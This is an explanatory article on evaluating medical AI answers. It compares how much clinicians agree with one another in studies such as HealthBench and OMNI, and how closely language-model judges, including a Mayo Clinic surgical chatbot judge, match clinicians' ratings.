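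Suppose two clinicians label 100 answers as safe or unsafe and disagree about 20. A judge can match only one of them on each of those 20, so its average agreement with them is at most 90%, which it reaches by matching both on the other 80. Even a judge with perfect medical knowledge couldn't exceed that, and it would score lower if both clinicians mislabeled the same answer.

How well a model judge compares with clinicians depends on how researchers measure the clinicians' agreement. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians mark models' answers to 200 exam-style questions as correct or incorrect. Pairs of physicians had an average kappa of 0.61. The average rose to 0.71 when the researchers compared each physician with the majority view of the other nine, because a majority vote evens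 out some individual differences. The best model judge had a kappa of 0.69 with the majority view of all ten. The fair comparison is with 0.71, which also measures agreement with a majority. Comparing the judge with 0.61 would make it look better than a physician. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) gives a similar warning about comparing judges with the average of two experts' ratings.

Doctors disagreed with one another long before chatbots. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30–40% or more, and they cite marked variation in diagnosing pneumonia, breast cancer and psychiatric conditions.

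### Whole answers or single sentences

Raters might disagree less if they had less to judge at a time. Bologna and colleagues tested this with 100 patient questions from K-QA. Each question had three answers, one each from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B. Two groups of three physicians each rated the answers to half of the questions.

The physicians rated each answer as a whole. In separate batches, they rated up to six randomly chosen sentences from each answer. They judged correctness, relevance and whether the answer communicated risks. The researchers merged the five-point scale into three grades because finer distinctions added variation but no useful information.

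Agreement was measured with Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of grades. With three grades, chance agreement is 1/3, however often the raters use each grade.

| Criterion | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentences combined into one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

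When physicians rated individual sentences, the share of pairs giving the same grade for correctness rose from about 83% (kappa 0.74) to about 93% (kappa 0.90), probably because a physician can check a single statement against what they know. For relevance, rating sentences reduced agreement from about 81% to 55%.

The physician's answer to one of the questions, "what causes ringworm?", ends with a sentence that mentions antifungal treatment. One rater could reasonably mark that sentence relevant and another irrelevant, even if both accept the answer as a whole. A physician in the study called the sentence ratings "kind of tricky" because the highlighted text still depended on its context.

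Communicating risks had low agreement in every format, probably because missing warnings are as hard to spot as other omissions.

The high figure for correctness needs some caution because nearly every sentence was correct, and Randolph's kappa does not adjust for that. If 95% of the labels were "correct", two raters would agree at least 90% of the time by chance, and the usual kappa for 93% agreement would be only about 0.3. The physicians clearly agreed that most sentences were correct, but they might not agree on which few were wrong.

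The usual kappa, by contrast, can understate agreement. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two clinicians had kappas between 0.00 and 0.18 despite high percentage agreement, and their rare disagreements were all about borderline cases. The difference between a kappa of 0.9 in one study and 0.2 in another may therefore be due more to the formula and the mix of labels than to the raters.

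### Why the physicians' answers scored 0.78 and 0.99

The format also changed which answers looked best. These are the average scores from 0 to 1, with the average length in tokens:

| | Physicians | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 106 | 124 | 170 |
| Correctness, whole answer | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Correctness, by sentence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Relevance, whole answer | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
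| Relevance, by sentence | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Communicating risks, whole answer | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Communicating risks, by sentence | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The physicians' replies ranked last for correctness when raters judged whole answers, but first when they judged individual sentences. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters confused length with quality and marked short answers down for correctness when they wanted more detail. The study's definition of correctness supports this, because it covers scientific evidence, appropriate certainty and logical consistency but not the amount of detail.

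But raters who score one sentence at a time can't take marks off for what the rest of the answer leaves out. Rating by sentence may therefore remove a fair penalty for omissions along with an unfair penalty for brevity. For example, Llama's longer answers had more room for warnings and, when rated whole, scored well above the physicians' for communicating risks, yet the sentence ratings put all three sources within 0.02 of each other. Length also can't explain all the differences in scores, since the physicians' answers still scored lowest for relevance when rated by sentence.

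The sentence scores seem more trustworthy for comparing systems on correctness, but someone still has to read the whole answer to decide whether it tells the patient enough.

### Three sentences and the rule for combining them

Rating six sentences took 460 seconds per answer on average, compared with 239 for the whole answer. Bologna and colleagues found that rating only three sentences took about as long as rating the whole answer. Scores from three sentences had a correlation above 0.8 with scores from six, and for correctness and risks they varied less between raters than whole-answer scores did.

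Rating only a sample of an answer's sentences suits comparisons of systems, where errors average out over many answers. It is riskier for deciding whether one answer is safe. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer contains a wrong dose, a random sample of three sentences misses it 62.5% of the time, and a sample of six misses it 25% of the time.

Agreement on whole answers also depends on how the sentence ratings are combined. For correctness, one incorrect sentence made the whole answer incorrect. For relevance and risks, one good sentence was enough for the answer to pass. Suppose two physicians agree that five of six sentences are correct but disagree about the sixth. They agree on 83% of the sentences but give opposite verdicts on the answer under the correctness rule. Averaging the sentence ratings would have given scores of 1 and 0.83 instead.

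Whether sentence ratings appear to improve agreement on risks depends on the rule used. Agreement was 0.43 for single sentences and 0.24 for whole answers, but it fell to 0.27 when Bologna and colleagues combined the sentence ratings. They therefore don't claim an improvement on this criterion.

Some of the disagreement may be within each physician. Near the end of the study, the physicians repeated their ratings of six answers. On whole answers, they gave the same grade as before 97% of the time for correctness and 86% for relevance, but only 47% for communicating risks. Six answers are too few for firm conclusions. Still, if a physician can't reproduce their own rating half the time, nobody should expect a judge to reproduce it. (GPT-4o, which the researchers also tried as a judge, agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other on correctness and relevance.)

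### 60,896 judgements from HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians about whether an answer met one of 34 criteria. At least two physicians graded each of the 29,511 combinations of answer and criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations.

Physicians disagreed 22.5% of the time, but much of their agreement could be due to chance because they marked the criterion as met in 77% of judgements. Two people who assigned labels at random in that proportion would disagree about 35% of the time. Kappa is therefore roughly 1 − 0.225 ÷ 0.354, or 0.36.

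The researchers then counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and calculated how much of the variation in these labels came from each source:

| Source | Share of the variation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others overall |
| The criterion | 15.8% | Answers meet some criteria more often than others |
| Unexplained | 81.8% | Everything else |

The first figure is the most useful because it shows that replacing the strictest physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. When the researchers removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the share of disputed cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The 15.8% means that some criteria are harder to meet than others, not that they are harder to agree about. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it.

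They treat the remaining 81.8% as noise particular to each case. This goes too far, because their model has no term for the answer, so this share also includes real differences in quality that both physicians recognised. By a rough calculation, about a quarter of the unexplained variance is probably real variation between answers. The labels have a total variance of 0.181, of which 0.148 is unexplained. Two physicians disagree on 22.5% of cases, and their disagreement contributes about half of 0.225, or 0.11, to the unexplained variance. That 0.11 is still by far the largest source of disagreement.

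Most attempts to predict disagreement between physicians failed. Medical specialty made little difference, although the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded. A model using features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion had an AUC of 0.58. A model using embeddings of the full text did no better than chance.

### Missing context and borderline answers

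Missing information was one of the few things that did matter. Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations according to the type of uncertainty in them:

| Conversation | Disputed cases | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | – |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Odds are the number of cases where something happens divided by the number where it doesn't. For conversations with missing context, the odds of a dispute are 28 to 72, or 0.39. For conversations without uncertainty, they are 13.2 to 86.8, or 0.15. The odds ratio is therefore about 2.55, although the probability of a dispute is only about 2.1 times as high. An odds ratio of 1.01 means practically no difference.

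This pattern makes sense for the headache question from earlier. If the patient hasn't said whether she is pregnant, one physician may want the chatbot to ask and another may accept general advice with a warning. But when the evidence for a treatment is mixed, both physicians can know this and agree that a good answer should say so.

Developers could therefore reduce disagreement by adding missing details to test questions, but probably only modestly. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and physicians may have graded the three groups on different criteria, which could account for part of the gap. Adding details would also make the test less realistic, since patients often leave them out.

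Physicians also agreed more about clearly good answers than about doubtful ones. They disagreed in 1.9% of cases where an answer passed nearly all its criteria, and in 38.5% where it passed fewer than half. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers measured the answer's quality using the same physicians' votes.

In a study by Zheng and colleagues, two separate groups of physicians applied the same checklists to 11 models' answers, with each group making 82,500 decisions. The researchers measured agreement using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It averaged 0.772, ranging from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5's answers to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2's.

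Where agreement was low, the answers were often plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. For example, two physicians can disagree about whether "see a doctor if it gets worse" meets a criterion on emergency warning signs. Agreement therefore depends partly on which chatbot wrote the answers, and a test set full of obviously good and bad answers will make both the clinicians and the rubric look more reliable.

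### Fifteen clinicians and ten criteria

The HealthBench criteria were yes-or-no items. Agreement can be quite different on a general scale, as it was for OMNI, a rubric that Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) describe in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*. OMNI has ten criteria, including accuracy, safety, completeness, empathy and referencing. Raters answer each on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, or choose "not applicable".

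Fifteen doctors and pharmacists used the rubric to score 250 items, making 9,600 ratings in total. The items included answers to health questions on Reddit, health images and videos, answers to pharmacists' training questions, and letters between doctors. Three or four clinicians rated each item.

| Measure | Range across the four tasks |
|---|---|
| Same grade | 30.8% to 53.4% |
| Same side of the scale | 59.3% to 79.6% |
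| Gwet's AC2 | 0.49 to 0.80 |

The second row merges "agree" with "strongly agree", and "disagree" with "strongly disagree". Much of the disagreement between clinicians was evidently about how strongly they agreed or disagreed, which matters little if the developer only needs a pass or fail. Gwet's AC2 corrects for chance agreement and is less sensitive to one grade being very common. The version used here also gives partial credit when two grades are close but not identical.

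Chance could still explain much of the raters' agreement on which side of the scale an answer belongs. In the Reddit task, over 90% of the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were positive on nine of the ten criteria, so two raters would agree on those criteria at least 81% of the time by chance. Clinicians outside the project might agree less, since all 15 raters were investigators on the study.

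The instructions may add to the disagreement. OMNI tells raters to imagine an expert's answer and compare the real one with it, so two clinicians who imagine different answers will judge by different standards. Only 3 of the 15 raters felt "very confident" about using this method, and 8 felt "somewhat confident".

More specific criteria seem to help clinicians agree. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) linked each criterion that makes a medical claim to a passage in its source. Three physicians who used the criteria to grade answers about lab reports had an average macro-F1 of 0.904. This is well above the figure in Zheng and colleagues' study, although the tasks differ and all the answers came from one model. The score was higher for calculations (0.962) than for applying evidence to the patient (0.801). A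 precise criterion can specify which number to look for, but physicians still have to judge whether advice fits a particular person.

### Noise to average out or information to keep

Researchers usually handle disagreement by averaging the ratings or taking a majority vote. This works when the errors are random, which is why Soni and Demner-Fushman could rank systems reliably even though the medical students who rated the answers often disagreed about individual ones.

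Averaging clinicians' ratings works less well when they disagree for consistent reasons. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists received the same instructions and used a calibrated rubric to rate 360 answers about mental health on eight criteria. Their intraclass correlations were between 0.09 and 0.30, below the common minimum of 0.40. Some psychiatrists consistently gave higher scores than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each explained their ratings with a coherent clinical philosophy.

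If lenient psychiatrists give a chatbot 3.8 on average and strict ones give it 2.2, a panel of two lenient members and one strict member would average 3.27, and a panel of one lenient member and two strict members would average 2.73. With a pass mark of 3, whether the chatbot passes would depend on which psychiatrists the developer hired.

This seems to conflict with HealthBench, where a physician's general strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation. The format probably explains some of the difference. A clinician's philosophy is less likely to affect the answer to "Does the answer mention emergency care?" than to "How safe is this answer from 1 to 5?" The three psychiatrists' views may also have differed unusually widely, whereas HealthBench had 186 physicians.

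Disagreement can also expose a gap in the rubric. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), two raters agreed on 82.8% of labels for harm, but kappa was only 0.22. Nearly all their disagreements concerned emergency questions that a model had answered in unintelligible or evasive Hausa. One rater counted a useless answer to an emergency as harmful and the other didn't, and the rubric had no rule for such answers. The raters later settled the disputed labels, but the study still gives 0.22 as the reliability of the harm score. This is the right figure to report because later agreement doesn't show that the original instructions were clear.

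It makes sense to look at why clinicians disagree about an answer before averaging their scores. If they made mistakes, a vote is fine. If they read a criterion differently, the developer should rewrite it and have them score the answers again. If they differ in clinical values, the results should show the disagreement, especially on self-harm, where an average of 3 might mean that one clinician thinks an answer is good and another thinks it is dangerous.

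Many datasets have too few raters to tell these cases apart. In HealthBench, 94.1% of the combinations had exactly two graders, so most disputes were one against one. In the larger part of Philipp and colleagues' dataset, two physicians rated each answer and a tenth member of the panel stepped in when they couldn't settle it, which resolved 91.6% of the open cases. A third opinion helps less than it appears to, because when two physicians have split between "correct" and "incorrect", a third vote for either one creates a majority even if the next ten physicians would split evenly. Publishing the individual votes alongside the final label would at least let readers distinguish a 2–1 decision from a unanimous one.

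## Language-model judges measured against clinicians

Developers may let a language-model judge score thousands more answers on its own if it agrees with clinicians often enough. Published results range from near-perfect agreement to almost none, but the studies used different rubrics, answers and clinicians as well as different judges.

### How developers build a judge

A judge is an ordinary language model with a detailed prompt. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, describe one that a team at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital system, built to check a chatbot for surgical patients. These are its main parts:

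| Part | What the team chose |
|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 2.5 Flash, set to give replies that are as repeatable as possible |
| Inputs | The patient's question, the chatbot's answer, the type of operation, and passages from approved medical guidance |
| Rubric | A decision tree. Is the question one the chatbot should answer? If so, is the answer accurate, relevant and safe? If not, did the chatbot decline? |
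| Help with hard cases | Sample answers with the correct labels, and rules for borderline subjects such as medication and emergency symptoms |
| Output | A label, the reasons for it, the supporting passage, any safety concern and the judge's confidence, in a format that software can read |

If a similar judge checked Answer B against the hospital record, its verdict should be that the chatbot should answer the question, but that the stated reason for the antibiotics is wrong, with the chest X-ray as evidence. A physician who doubted the verdict could then look up the X-ray instead of reviewing the case from the beginning.

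Some other judges receive only the question, the answer and a list of criteria, and return all the scores at once.

A judge's accuracy can depend heavily on its instructions. In a review, Genovese and colleagues describe a GPT-4o judge that scored medical answers from 0 to 3 on six criteria. With a basic prompt, its scores were off by 1.20 points on average. Adding examples that experts had scored reduced the error to 0.94, and adding detailed scoring guidelines reduced it to 0.62. But in another study from the same review, examples made GPT-4o worse at judging summaries of patients' records.

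### Mayo Clinic's 1,285 interactions

Between March and August 2026, 112 patients had 1,285 interactions with the Mayo chatbot. Two physicians labelled each interaction independently and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician's help if necessary. The judge then labelled the same interactions.

| Physicians' label | Interactions | Judge gave the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable question, good answer | 884 | 94.1% |
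| Suitable question, poor or missing answer | 324 | 90.7% |
| Unsuitable question, handled properly | 44 | 95.5% |
| Unsuitable question, answered anyway | 33 | 84.9% |

Overall agreement with the physicians was 93.1% (kappa 0.852). A judge that labelled every interaction as a good answer to a suitable question would have agreed with them only 68.8% of the time, so approving everything can't explain this result.

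The team refined the judge's prompt using 132 simulated questions that two physicians wrote for the chatbot, then applied the final version unchanged to the real patients' interactions. The result therefore doesn't come from tuning the judge on the test cases. Philipp and colleagues, by contrast, chose their best combination of judges using the same 200 questions they tested it on, and they acknowledge that this may make its results look too good.

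With the four labels merged into "correct" and "incorrect", the judge caught 322 of the 357 incorrect responses. It also flagged 50 responses that the physicians had accepted. It flagged half of these for not answering the precise question, such as when a symptom should go away, and another ten for giving a generic or overcautious instruction to call emergency services.

Some of the incorrect responses were probably easy to catch, because the category includes cases where the chatbot had no information to offer. The chatbot and the judge also used the same Gemini model, which could make the judge more lenient or cause it to miss mistakes it would also make. Each patient contributed about 11 interactions on average, often about the same operation, so the effective sample is somewhat smaller than the number of interactions.

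### Rare diseases, with and without a reference

*Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on accuracy alone. Seven models answered 25 common questions about complex lymphatic anomalies, a group of four rare diseases in which the lymphatic system develops abnormally. Three specialists rated each answer from 1 to 5 and agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85.

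GPT-4's answers got the highest average score, 4.77, so the researchers used them as reference answers and tested the judges on the other 150. The table shows how closely each judge's ranking of the answers matched the specialists' (Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings).

| Judge | With the reference | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 |
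| Qwen3-32B | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.51 | 0.18 |

(Elsewhere, the paper reports about 0.66 for both GPT-4 and GPT-4o without a reference.) BERTScore, the best of the study's four similarity measures, reached 0.41. The two GPT judges did clearly better than BERTScore even without a reference, while the weakest judge was practically useless without one.

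Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge that scores too generously can still correlate well with specialists. Gemma gave one model's answers an average of 3.76, compared with the specialists' 2.93. When the researchers merged the scores into "low" (1 to 3) and "high" (4 or 5), GPT-4's correlation with the specialists fell from 0.76 to 0.51. The lower figure is more relevant to a developer who needs to pass or fail each answer.

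Prompt wording hardly affected the GPT judges. With the reference, their correlations stayed between 0.70 and 0.76 whether the prompt only asked for a score or described every point on the scale.

They were also consistent, except on one answer about whether one of the diseases can be inherited. The specialists had scored it 5, but over 50 repeats GPT-4o scored it 5 in 52% of runs, 3 in 14% and 1 in 34%. A developer who ran the judge once would have had about a one in three chance of recording a perfect answer as completely wrong.

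### GPT-4o and the six physicians

Bologna and colleagues gave GPT-4o nearly the same instructions as they gave their six physicians. It agreed with the physicians on correctness and relevance at least as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement on communicating risks was lower.

This comparison favors GPT-4o more than it appears to, because the researchers compared GPT-4o with the physicians' average rating but compared the physicians with one another. Randolph's kappa can also be high just because most answers are good. If 88% of the answers were correct, a judge that rated every answer correct would have a kappa of (0.88 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 0.82, compared with the physicians' 0.74 for whole answers.

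Rating each sentence separately had helped the physicians agree about correctness, but it helped the judge less. It improved the judge's agreement with the physicians on correctness and risks when the researchers compared ratings of individual sentences, but reduced it on all three criteria when they combined those ratings into one verdict per answer.

### Why 90% agreement can mean nothing

Suppose clinicians label 100 answers, 90 as complete and 10 as incomplete. Judge X calls every answer complete. Judge Y reads the answers and makes some mistakes.

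| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Complete answers it passes | 90 of 90 | 83 of 90 |
| Incomplete answers it catches | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Agreement with the clinicians | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90% | 78.8% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.53 |

Both judges agree with the clinicians 90% of the time, but only Judge Y is useful. Judge X calls every answer "complete", so it matches the clinicians on the 90 complete answers. Its chance agreement is therefore also 90%, and its kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 0.

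*LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can make real results hard to interpret. Four models each answered 270 patient-facing questions from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention website. Three people with clinical or public health training labelled each of the 1,080 answers on eight criteria, and the researchers took the middle label as correct. Five open models then judged the answers without a reference. The table shows how often they chose the correct label.

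| Criterion | Average of five judges | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.99 | 0.99 to 0.99 |
| Agreement with scientific consensus | 0.98 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Bias | 0.97 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.79 | 0.57 to 0.93 |
| Extent of harm | 0.70 | 0.41 to 0.91 |
| Missing content | 0.68 | 0.13 to 0.89 |
| Empathy | 0.49 | 0.30 to 0.61 |

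Most of the labels for the criteria in the top rows were favourable, which may explain the high scores there. All five judges scored 0.99 on grammar, as they would if 99% of the answers were grammatical and they passed every answer. Llama 3-70B and Prometheus 2 have identical figures for all eight criteria, probably because both gave nearly every answer the most common label, although the table may contain an error.

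Diekmann and colleagues acknowledge that the skewed labels make it hard to tell whether the judges can detect rare problems, so they had ChatGPT write 35 plausible answers that contradicted the scientific consensus. The judges missed only one, the false claim that people can catch Kyasanur Forest disease, a tick-borne infection, from unpasteurised milk. This is good evidence that the judges weren't approving every answer on scientific consensus. But the test covered only 35 answers, all with deliberate errors, and none of the other seven criteria.

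### HealthBench's grader

According to Borgohain and Mariathas, OpenAI tested GPT-4.1, HealthBench's grader, against physicians' verdicts on the benchmark's 34 shared criteria and reported a macro-F1 of 0.709. Some later papers give 0.79, which is probably 0.709 with the second zero missing. The 0.709 figure is almost certainly right, because *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reran the test on 3,000 of the cases and got 0.707. HealthBench labels that come from GPT-4.1, including those DeLucia and colleagues used to test judges of completeness, are therefore less reliable than a score of 0.79 would suggest.

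Macro-F1 gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, so it is harder to inflate than raw agreement. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs* reports that random guessing scores 0.5. Physicians marked HealthBench's criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of their verdicts but have a macro-F1 of about 0.44.

A score of 0.709 is well above both but far from perfect. Physicians agree with one another at roughly the same level, so by this measure GPT-4.1 may grade about as well as a typical physician.

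*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for testing medical AI against patients' real outcomes, gives more detailed counts that show where GPT-4.1 struggles as a judge. It compares the model's verdicts with those of pairs of clinicians in 5,105 cases, apparently from HealthBench.

| | Both clinicians said yes | Clinicians disagreed | Both clinicians said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 said yes | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
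| GPT-4.1 said no | 221 | 208 | 205 |

Where the clinicians agreed with each other, GPT-4.1 matched their verdict 87.9% of the time. Marking every criterion as met would have matched it 88.3% of the time. GPT-4.1's kappa on these cases is about 0.40, so its agreement with the clinicians is better than chance, but it marked the criterion as met in 246 of the 451 cases where both clinicians had marked it as not met. If the criterion were that the answer tells a patient with chest pain to go to hospital, this kind of error would give credit to an answer in which neither clinician found that advice.

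### Eleven criteria in Rwanda

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave language-model judges a more open task. Community health workers in Rwanda wrote questions they might ask when treating patients, and language models and local clinicians answered them. Six other Rwandan clinicians and five language-model judges scored about 3,000 answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including medical consensus, omissions, likelihood of harm, clarity and understanding of the local context. The answers were for health workers, not patients, but most of the criteria would suit answers to either.

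Two clinicians scored each answer separately, then discussed any scores that were more than one point apart. All the language-model judges received the same prompt, with the full rubric and four examples of human scores. Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

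| Judge | Equivalent on | Overall tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 of 11 criteria | Close to the clinicians |
| MedGemma | 3 | More lenient |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Much harsher |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Much more lenient |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | More lenient |

(The paper's discussion credits GPT-5 with only one.) So whether a chatbot passed could depend on which judge the developer chose. Gemini's odds of giving an answer a higher score were almost six times the clinicians', while GPT-5's were about a third of the clinicians'.

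Even equivalence on four of 11 criteria may overstate how well Claude matched the clinicians, because equivalence here concerns average scores. A judge that ignored the answers and always gave the clinicians' average would be equivalent on every criterion. Agreement on individual answers was poor. The average weighted kappa, which penalises larger differences more, was 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, compared with 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two judges.

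Combining the judges' scores helped a little. The best weighted combination was equivalent to the clinicians on five criteria, but the researchers had chosen the weights to fit these same clinicians' scores, so it might do worse on new answers. A simple average of all five judges' scores was equivalent on only one criterion.

Every judge failed on demographic bias, giving almost all the answers a perfect score while the local clinicians found some of them biased. For four of the five judges, the gap with the clinicians was also wider in Kinyarwanda than in English, although the difference was uncertain for Gemini.

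Language-model judges are appealing because they are much cheaper than clinicians. Assessing an answer cost $9.17 with a clinician and about 12 cents with Claude, the most expensive of the models. Williams and colleagues deliberately kept the prompt simple, and they think that adding Rwandan guidelines and information about local diseases might narrow the gap between the models' assessments and the clinicians'.

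The rubric also has to include local knowledge. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, replacing foreign emergency numbers, drugs and guidelines with Japanese ones. The automated grader reversed its verdict on 17.7% of the modified criteria when the adapted version replaced a plain translation, compared with 7.3% when it simply graded again. A judge that faithfully follows a translated rubric can therefore penalise good advice for Japanese patients.

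### Ten arthritis cases

In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that suggests treatments for patients to discuss with their doctors. Three rheumatologists and GPT-5 scored its output for ten cases as unacceptable (1), acceptable (2) or excellent (3).

| Criterion | Rheumatologists' average | GPT-5's average |
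|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Factual consistency | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Suitability of the treatment | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Taking account of the patient's preferences | 2.4 | 2.8 |

GPT-5 gave higher grades on all four criteria, by 0.1 to 0.5 points. With only ten cases, changing one grade by one point moves the average by 0.1, so the smallest difference could come from a single grade. The half-point gap on treatment is harder to dismiss because it concerns whether the patient would get the right drug.

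The judge was sometimes stricter than the three rheumatologists, scoring as unsafe two outputs that all of them had accepted. Its low safety scores were for missing details about doses and monitoring. It generally followed guidelines closely, while the rheumatologists also drew on experience and newer evidence.

Pairs of rheumatologists agreed on average 33% of the time about whether an output was factually acceptable. With GPT-5 added to the panel, the average for all pairs rose to 43%. The rise is weak evidence that GPT-5 judged facts well, because the average and spread of its scores imply that it gave eight of the ten cases a 2, the middle grade. A rater who nearly always picks that grade will often agree with another rater.

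### Why the results differ

The larger studies asked their judges to do quite different things:

| Study | What the judge decided | What it could check the answer against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaco and colleagues | One of four labels | Approved guidance | Kappa 0.85 |
| Zhao, Oh and colleagues | Accuracy, from 1 to 5 | A reference answer | Correlation up to 0.76 |
| HealthBench | Whether the answer met one criterion | The criterion | Macro-F1 0.71 |
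| Diekmann and colleagues | Eight labels | Nothing | Raw agreement 0.49 to 0.99 |
| Williams and colleagues | Eleven scores, from 1 to 5 | Nothing | Average kappa 0.22 |

These measures aren't directly comparable, but judges that had something to check answers against generally did better. The best evidence comes from the rare-disease study, which tested the same judges on the same answers with and without a reference. Without it, four of the six did clearly worse, and GPT-4o did worse by a smaller margin. An approved source can help in a similar way. If a patient asks when to stop a blood thinner before surgery, a judge with the hospital's instructions can check the answer against them instead of having to supply the correct answer itself.

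Closed questions are easier for language-model judges than open ones. In *Calibrated?* (2026), GPT-5 mini judged whether medical answers were clinically correct under written guidelines. It agreed with an intensive care clinician on 89% of 82 answers, with a kappa of 0.78. There is no comparable test for empathy, on which Diekmann and colleagues' judges did worst. A yes-or-no question can still be open, though. Physicians disagree about more than a fifth of the cases under HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria. Judges also do badly on omissions, even when the rubric explicitly covers them.

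The share of bad answers affects the results even if the judge stays the same. In Mayo's test, 28% of the responses were incorrect, and the judge caught 90.2% of those while wrongly flagging 5.4% of the correct ones. Suppose the chatbot improved until only 5% of its responses were incorrect, and the judge kept the same error rates:

| | 28% incorrect | 5% incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with physicians | 93.4% | 94.4% |
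| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Flagged responses that are really incorrect | 87% | 47% |

Agreement would rise slightly, but more than half of the judge's warnings would be false alarms. A developer therefore needs to know how many bad answers the judge caught and how many good ones it flagged, and to recheck both numbers when the chatbot changes.

How much clinicians agree with each other limits how closely any judge can match them. The rare-disease specialists agreed closely, so the judges had a consistent standard to match. The three rheumatologists never all agreed on whether an output was factually acceptable, so no judge could have matched all of them in any of the ten cases. For *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians independently checked whether answers met 911 criteria and agreed on 75.6% (kappa = 0.51). Studies also differ in how well a judge must perform to be acceptable. Zhao and colleagues,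 who wrote the lab-report criteria with a source for each medical claim, would accept an automated grader whose macro-F1 was no lower than the lower quartile of their three physicians' scores. A grader could therefore be accepted even if it performed worse than the typical physician.

Newer judges ought to be better, but these studies can't show by how much, because the rubrics and answers changed along with the models. Within the Rwandan study, GPT-5 was equivalent to the clinicians on fewer criteria than MedGemma, a smaller medical model. One of the more recent judges is GPT-5.5 in *HealMed*, and its results varied greatly by language:

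| Language | Scores within one point of the expert's | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | 95.6% | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 88.9% | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 64.4% | 0.11 |

The concordance coefficient is 1 when a judge's scores are identical to the experts', and it falls if the judge ranks answers differently or is stricter or more lenient than they are. GPT-5.5 was stricter than the Chinese and Japanese experts, so not every newer judge is too generous. The Japanese experts' high marks may also have left little variation for the judge to match. With only 45 answers per language, it is too early to conclude that GPT-5.5 can't judge Japanese answers.

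A judge that disagrees with clinicians may be right. The GPT-4o judge that Genovese and colleagues describe detected an error that the human reviewers had missed: an answer about asthma included drugs for other conditions. Some of the Mayo chatbot's answers that the judge flagged as too vague may have left patients unsure when to call the surgeon.

*Position* shows that agreement alone can't establish whether GPT-4.1 or the clinicians are more accurate. If GPT-4.1 were wrong whenever it and the two clinicians weren't unanimous, it would be 66.2% accurate and the clinicians 87.6%. If it were always right, the clinicians would be 78.5% accurate. Both possibilities fit the counts of yes and no equally well, so finding out who was right would require checking the disputed answers against medical evidence or patient outcomes.

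## Systematic errors of language-model judges and ways to reduce them

Some of a judge's mistakes do not average out over many answers because they consistently favour certain kinds of answer, such as longer ones or ones that resemble the judge's own writing.

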